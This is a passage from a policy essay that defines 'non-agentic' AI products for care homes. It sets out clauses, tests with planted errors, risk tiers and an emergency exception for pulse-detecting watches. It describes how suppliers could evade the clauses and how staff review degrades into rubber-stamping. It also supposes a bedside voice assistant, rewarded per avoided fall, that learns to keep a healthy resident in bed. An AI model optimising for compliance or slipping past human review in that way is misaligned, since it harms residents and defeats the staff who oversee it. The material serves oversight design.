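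8. **Training.** Nobody has trained, tuned or selected the product by how long people use it or how often they do what it suggests.
9. **Alarms.** Each alarm has a named person who must act on it within a stated time, and a deputy.
10. **Changes.** The label lapses after any listed change until somebody repeats the relevant checks.

The clauses on review, contact and alarms concern the people around the product, so a product can lose the non-agentic label when a home cuts its night staff, even if the software stays the same. This is deliberate, because a nurse who has no time to refuse will carry out whatever the software recommends. The alarm clause has little to do with agency, but it is included because someone else must act when the product can't. A home may still buy a product that fails a clause, but as an agentic product with the controls it needs.

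### Scope, permissions and memory

The clause on purpose and unit stops a supplier from labelling only the language model while selling the loop around it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also classifies agents by the design of the whole system instead of the abilities of the model. The evidence for the clause is a version number, a copy of the settings and one sentence on the use, such as "tells registered nurses how likely a resident is to fall tonight". Two programs that exchange data should count as one product, because a supplier could otherwise evade the clause by selling the fall-risk score under one contract and a rota program that reads it under another.

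The definition needs to list who receives the system's output, because "caregiver" can mean a nurse or a daughter. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson and Hanson, 2024) reports that more than 52 million adults in the European Union care for a relative or friend every week, while long-term care employs 6.3 million people. A product for home care will often reach someone with no clinical training and no colleague to ask. To check that the product meets the definition, the buyer should take the list of permissions from its own computer system, not from the brochure, and have a tester attempt a forbidden change. A manager can defeat the definition without changing the software by telling staff to carry out every instruction on the screen, so the contract should forbid such an order.

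A log of who started each run is enough evidence for the start clause. The clause should allow only one run per request, because the likely evasion is a standing request, in which a nurse presses a button at nine in the evening and the product then runs every ten minutes until morning "at her request".

To test the silence clause, a tester leaves a set of sample outputs unanswered overnight, then checks that the care plan and rota have not changed. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* similarly describes advisory software as needing explicit human approval and making no automated changes. Suppliers can satisfy the wording with an "approve all" button, which lets a user approve sixty outputs with one click. The use of such a button is clear if the log shows sixty approvals in the same second.

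Memory lets a product follow a plan over many uses or learn which phrase works on which resident. Khalil, Ahmad and Ali (2025), in *Redefining Elderly Care with Agentic AI*, describe companions that recall past conversations and adjust their tone to the user. They count this as a benefit, and it may well be one, since a companion without memory would have to ask a widow every evening whether she is married. But a companion with this kind of memory can't have the label. A total ban on memory would be dangerous, though. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026), a survey of AI in American home care, describes a pill dispenser that prevents overdoses by tracking the tablets it has already released. The clause therefore allows a product to remember listed items, such as a count of doses.

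To check the memory clause, a tester asks the same questions before and after deleting everything that isn't on the list. The answers should match, apart from the product's usual variation. A product can get round the clause by writing a note in the resident's care record and reading it the next day, while its supplier truthfully says that the product stores nothing. The outputs clause prevents this if the product has no permission to write to the record.

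### Contact, training and alarms

A resident may depend on a product because it is the only voice she hears after supper, or she may be unable to weigh what it says. Capacity can vary with the time and the decision, so someone who can decide at noon whether to chat with a companion may not be able to judge an instruction at three in the morning. The evidence for the contact clause is an assessment of the residents who will hear the product, covering the kind of decision it will influence and the time of day it will speak. A supplier might evade the clause by describing the product as "for all adults" and leaving the home to find out who can't use it safely.

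The training clause covers what the developer rewarded. Barratt (2025), in *What kind of intelligence belongs in aged care?*, includes this among three questions for anyone introducing AI into aged care. Developers can easily measure falls avoided, tasks completed and time saved, but comfort and autonomy are harder to measure. A bedside voice assistant rewarded for each avoided fall could learn to keep a healthy woman in bed all day. The supplier should list every reward used in training, every comparison between versions in real use, and the figures it used to choose which version to keep.

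Suppliers can hide a forbidden reward under a harmless name. "User satisfaction" may include the length of a conversation, and "successful outcome" may mean that the nurse accepted the suggestion. Many products also run on a chat model from another company, which will have rewarded answers that people liked during training. The supplier usually can't produce that company's training records, so it can't honestly sign the clause, and the product remains unclassified even if it passes behavioural tests.

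Each alarm needs a named person on the rota to respond to it, because "staff will respond" gives the duty to nobody in particular. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of bedside AI, recommends that managers designate accountable roles, set out how nurses escalate a concern, and monitor signs that staff have stopped noticing alerts. Timed drills can show how quickly staff respond. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concerns companies that monitor their own AI agents, but the intervals it proposes measuring are useful here too: from the event to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy.

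Suppose a mat raises an alarm 20 seconds after a resident falls. The carer looks at her phone four minutes later and reaches the room three minutes after that. The resident has waited 7 minutes and 20 seconds, but a supplier could truthfully advertise a response time of 20 seconds. The contract should set a limit for the whole interval from the fall to the carer's arrival.

### Two checks on review

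The review clause requires a test of the staff and the software together, because a supplier's accuracy figure can't show whether they will cope when the software performs poorly. Researchers at Ohio State University gave 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses ten past intensive care cases each. The participants worked without AI, with a predicted risk, with notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both, according to the researchers' own account in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while wrong predictions made it fall sharply, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*. The first author, Dane Morey, concludes in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* that people and AI together must be able to cope when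 the algorithm performs poorly.

The simplest check is to divide the available time by the number of decisions. In an invented example, a product makes 60 recommendations during a night shift, and the nurse has 90 minutes free of other duties:

90 minutes ÷ 60 recommendations = 1.5 minutes for each.

Whether that is enough depends on the task. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. A note is longer than a recommendation, so the figures are not directly comparable. But at that pace, 60 reviews would take four and a half hours, and the nurse could complete only 20 in the 90 minutes available.

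The home should time its own nurses reviewing recommendations when they aren't rushed. If a typical review takes three minutes, the product keeps the label only if the home halves the number of recommendations or finds another 90 minutes of staff time. Nurses also have less time per review than the average during busy periods. If 30 of the recommendations arrive in an hour when the nurse has ten free minutes, she has 20 seconds for each.

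Enough time doesn't ensure that anybody uses it, so the home also needs to plant errors. Suppose testers insert 40 wrong recommendations into simulated shifts and the staff catch 28. The catch rate is 28 / 40 = 70 per cent. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. Write p for the observed rate, n for the number of errors and z for 1.96, the standard value for 95 per cent confidence. The Wilson interval, a common formula for proportions, is

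[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.70 and n = 40, this gives about 55 to 82 per cent.

Suppose 5 per cent of real recommendations are wrong, or three a night. If staff catch 70 per cent of these, they would miss about 27 in a month of 30 nights. At the ends of the interval, they would miss about 40 or 16. To be confident that staff catch at least 80 per cent, a home would need them to find 37 of the 40 errors.

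The calculation treats the 40 errors as independent. If one careful nurse reviewed all of them, the testers would learn little about her colleagues, so they should spread the errors across different people and shifts. They should also include omissions, such as a recommendation that doesn't account for a new sleeping tablet. *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. People can remove most errors with proper review. The same source reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

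Between tests, the home can compare how often staff reject recommendations with how often the software is known to be wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, staff should reject about 30 in every 600, so a log with 600 approvals and no rejections is strong evidence that nobody is checking. The paper also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This takes longer, but it gives the nurse something to compare the recommendation with.

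The log should also show which records the nurse opened. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system checked financial drafts for planted errors. It caught a third of the errors when it looked up one figure and all of them when it looked up nine. The result doesn't transfer directly to nurses, but an approval given without opening the resident's record deserves suspicion for the same reason.

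### The five versions

The table shows how the clauses apply to the five versions of the fall-risk system. "Records" means the answer is in the supplier's documents, and "test" means the home has to test its own staff.

| Clause | A: score | B: one measure | C: draft change | D: new rota | E: bedside voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and unit | Records | Records | Records | Records | Records |
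| Outputs and recipients | Meets | Meets | Fails, changes the care plan | Fails, changes the rota | Fails unless staff fix the message |
| Start | Meets | Meets | Records | Fails | Fails, mat starts a conversation |
| Silence | Meets | Meets | Fails | Fails | Fails, voice carries on |
| Review | Test | Test | Fails on busy shifts | Fails, no review | Fails, no review |
| Memory | Records | Records | Records | Records | Records |
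| Contact | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Training | Records | Records | Records | Records | Fails if rewarded for compliance |
| Alarms | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Fails, calls nobody |
| Changes | Records | Records | Records | Records | Records |
| **Result** | Non-agentic if records and test are sound | Undecided until the test | Not non-agentic | Not non-agentic | Not non-agentic |

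Version A can get the label fairly easily, but the label doesn't show that the score is any good. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* compares a fall model for hospital patients with a four-item assessment by nurses. The model identified 46 per cent of the patients who fell and the nurses' assessment identified 58 per cent, but the model wrongly flagged fewer patients. If 100 out of 1,000 patients were going to fall, the model would flag 46 of them and 126 others, while the nurses' assessment would flag 58 and 252 others. At those rates, a home that replaced the assessment with the model would spare its staff needless precautions for 126 people but miss 12 more who fall. The home also has to decide who acts on a high score, even though version A raises no alarm.

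The decision on version B should rest on the test with planted errors, run with the screen exactly as the nurses will see it. Adding the hidden alternatives may not help, given how radiologists responded to ranked lists.

### When silence becomes consent

The supplier of version C can say that a nurse has the final word on every change to the care plan, because she has an hour to reject each draft. But a nurse who reads and accepts a draft leaves the same record as one who never saw it. Suppose the product writes 60 drafts in a shift and the nurse has time to read 40. The other 20 take effect unread, and if 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, on average one of those 20 will be a mistake.

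People who supervise software that is usually right tend to become slow, disengaged and prone to approve by reflex, according to research that *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) summarises.

The fix is to reverse the default, so that a draft lapses after an hour unless a nurse approves it. Version C then fits the level of autonomy that Xu and colleagues call "draft-for-sign-off", where the software writes nothing to other systems without explicit human approval. If it also meets the remaining clauses of the definition, it can be called non-agentic.

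With the repair, all 20 unread drafts lapse, although 19 were probably right. This may do more harm than good if every draft lowers a bed, since an unnecessary lowering does little harm, but it is justified if a wrong draft could cancel a night check. The home can reduce the loss by passing unread drafts to a second nurse, or by asking the supplier to send fewer and more important ones. If the home keeps the old default because it values the 19 changes, it has chosen an agentic product and should record it as one.

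### When words do the steering

Version E just sends sound to a speaker, so it would meet any definition that only forbids operating equipment or changing records. But it can still steer a confused resident by trying one phrase after another, and under the contact clause this is a reason not to call it non-agentic.

A carer at the bedside can find out why the resident sat up and help her. The voice can't, even if, as a supplier may argue, it says the same things a person would. If the supplier tunes the voice using the mat's signals, it rewards the voice for her compliance, so the system also fails the training clause.

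A redesigned version E could meet the clauses. When the mat registers movement, the system alerts a named carer and plays one sentence that staff recorded, such as "Anna is on her way to help you." The software no longer chooses the words, and the supplier doesn't tune anything based on whether the resident lies down. The sentence is true only if Anna comes, so the home has to measure how long she takes. A supplier might try to get around the clauses by offering 200 "recorded messages" and letting the software pick among them, but the software would then be choosing what to say, even if staff recorded every sentence.

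Companion chatbots for lonely people raise the same issue over a longer period. The National Council on Aging cites a 2025 trial in which a "friend" chatbot reduced anxiety by 30 to 35 per cent, compared with 45 to 50 per cent for traditional therapy. A home may reasonably want that benefit for a resident who has no therapist. But the chatbot still composes everything it says to a resident who may come to depend on it, so the home should treat it as an agentic product when buying it. The home should also not count engineered care as a substitute for a visit.

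### Raising the requirements with the harm

Planting errors in a program that forecasts how many staff a care home needs next month would be wasteful. Xu and colleagues sort uses into four tiers by the highest plausible harm that a wrong output could do in the intended workflow. Errors in R0 are administrative, and errors in R1 may misinform a patient. In R2, they may influence a diagnosis or treatment plan. In R3, they may cause immediate harm through a direct intervention or a time-critical action.

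The National Council on Aging lists 20 responsibilities of home-care workers and 20 of the agencies that employ them, with a benefit and a risk of AI for each. The table assigns some of these uses of AI to the four tiers, and the placements are judgements. All ten clauses apply in every tier, but each row adds evidence requirements to those in the row above.

| Tier | Example from home care | Evidence to add |
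|---|---|---|
| R0 | Forecasting staffing levels | Permissions list, log of changes |
| R1 | Planning a client's meals | Professional check of the content, list of training rewards |
| R2 | Suggesting changes to a care plan after a client starts walking more slowly | Full training records, planted errors on every kind of shift |
| R3 | Releasing tablets, responding to a lost pulse | Timed drills, tests without power or internet, an immediate stop |

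Two programs that do the same kind of task can belong in different tiers. Xu and colleagues put hospital automation, including scheduling, in R0, where a typical error is a mismatched appointment. Version D is also a scheduling program, but when it moves a night check, a resident who has fallen may lie on the floor for an extra hour. It belongs in at least R2, and in R3 when the residents are very frail.

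The same task can also fall into different tiers for different people. In *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, booking a follow-up visit is usually low-risk, but becomes riskier if the patient has severe symptoms or recent low blood pressure. A home could reassess the tier for every resident, but it would be simpler to use the tier of the frailest resident who will use the product. The tier should depend on clinical consequences, as *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* argues for intensive care. Technical sophistication is a poor guide, because a simple score may need more evidence than a complex agent that orders stationery.

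Buyers will often have to produce the evidence themselves. The National Council on Aging found very few rigorous, independent evaluations of the home-care products it examined. One maker claims 99.5 per cent accuracy for a camera that detects falls, but that figure means little without more detail. If five out of 1,000 movements were falls, a camera that never raised an alarm would also be 99.5 per cent accurate. The evidence from hospitals and clinics is also at an early stage. Xu and colleagues counted 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, but only six pilot deployments and six prospective studies with real patients.

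### Changes that void the label

Suppose the supplier of version A adds a connection to the rota program in a routine update. The model and the screen stay the same, but the product can now do what version D does. A new tool connection or a new permission to change records should therefore immediately void the whole classification.

Some other changes affect only part of it:

- A new or retrained model requires new training records and a new test with planted errors.
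- A different alarm threshold changes the number of alarms, so the home has to repeat its drills.
- New recipients or a new group of residents reopen the contact clause and the risk tier.
- A cut in night staff reopens the review and alarm clauses.
- A changed default, such as approval by silence, requires the overnight test again.

Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen requires no action. The evidence is a log of changes and a contractual duty to give notice before each change. Suppliers can unintentionally break this clause, because software that calls another company's model over the internet may change when that company updates the model. The contract should fix the model's version or require the supplier to pass on any notice of an update. The home can also run a small set of saved cases every week and investigate if the answers change.

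### When help cannot wait

A strict definition can also harm people. In February 2025, the FDA cleared a Google Pixel Watch 3 feature that detects a loss of pulse. According to the National Council on Aging, the watch vibrates and displays an alert if it finds no pulse. After about 15 seconds without a response or movement, it sounds an alarm and begins a countdown. If the wearer still doesn't respond, it contacts emergency services and gives them the wearer's location.

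The watch fails the silence clause just as version C does, because it acts when nobody answers. With version C, a nurse may ignore a draft because she is busy, so her silence is almost no evidence of whether the draft is right. But a person without a pulse can't answer, so her silence is part of the evidence that she needs help, and requiring her approval would make the function useless to the people it is for.

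Suppose, for illustration, that watches in 1,000 homes make 30 emergency calls in a year and three of them are real. Banning the watches from making these calls would prevent 27 wasted ambulance journeys but leave three people without help. Most buyers would accept the wasted journeys. If there were 3,000 false calls for every real one, the answer would be less clear, because ambulances might then reach other people late.

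*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that, in banks, an autonomous system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that relies on an unreliable person to take over. A care home that forbids software to act relies on its staff in the same way, so it should test them as strictly as it would have tested the software.

The definition should permit an emergency action as an explicit exception instead of stretching "non-agentic" to cover it. The label can name the exception, for example "non-agentic, except that it calls the emergency number when it detects no pulse and the wearer does not respond". Such an exception should cover one fixed action with a written trigger, and anyone nearby should be able to stop that action. It should apply only where waiting for a person would probably do more harm than a false alarm. Otherwise, a supplier could also describe rescheduling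 night checks as an emergency.

Whether the watch should make the emergency call itself also depends on the setting. In a care home with staff awake all night, an alarm to a named carer may bring help faster than an ambulance, and the carer can call one if necessary. Someone who lives alone between two visits a day has no such carer, so the case for letting the watch make the call is much stronger. The National Council on Aging warns that these devices may fail in homes without a stable internet or phone connection, so the buyer should test the emergency call at the person's own address before relying on it.
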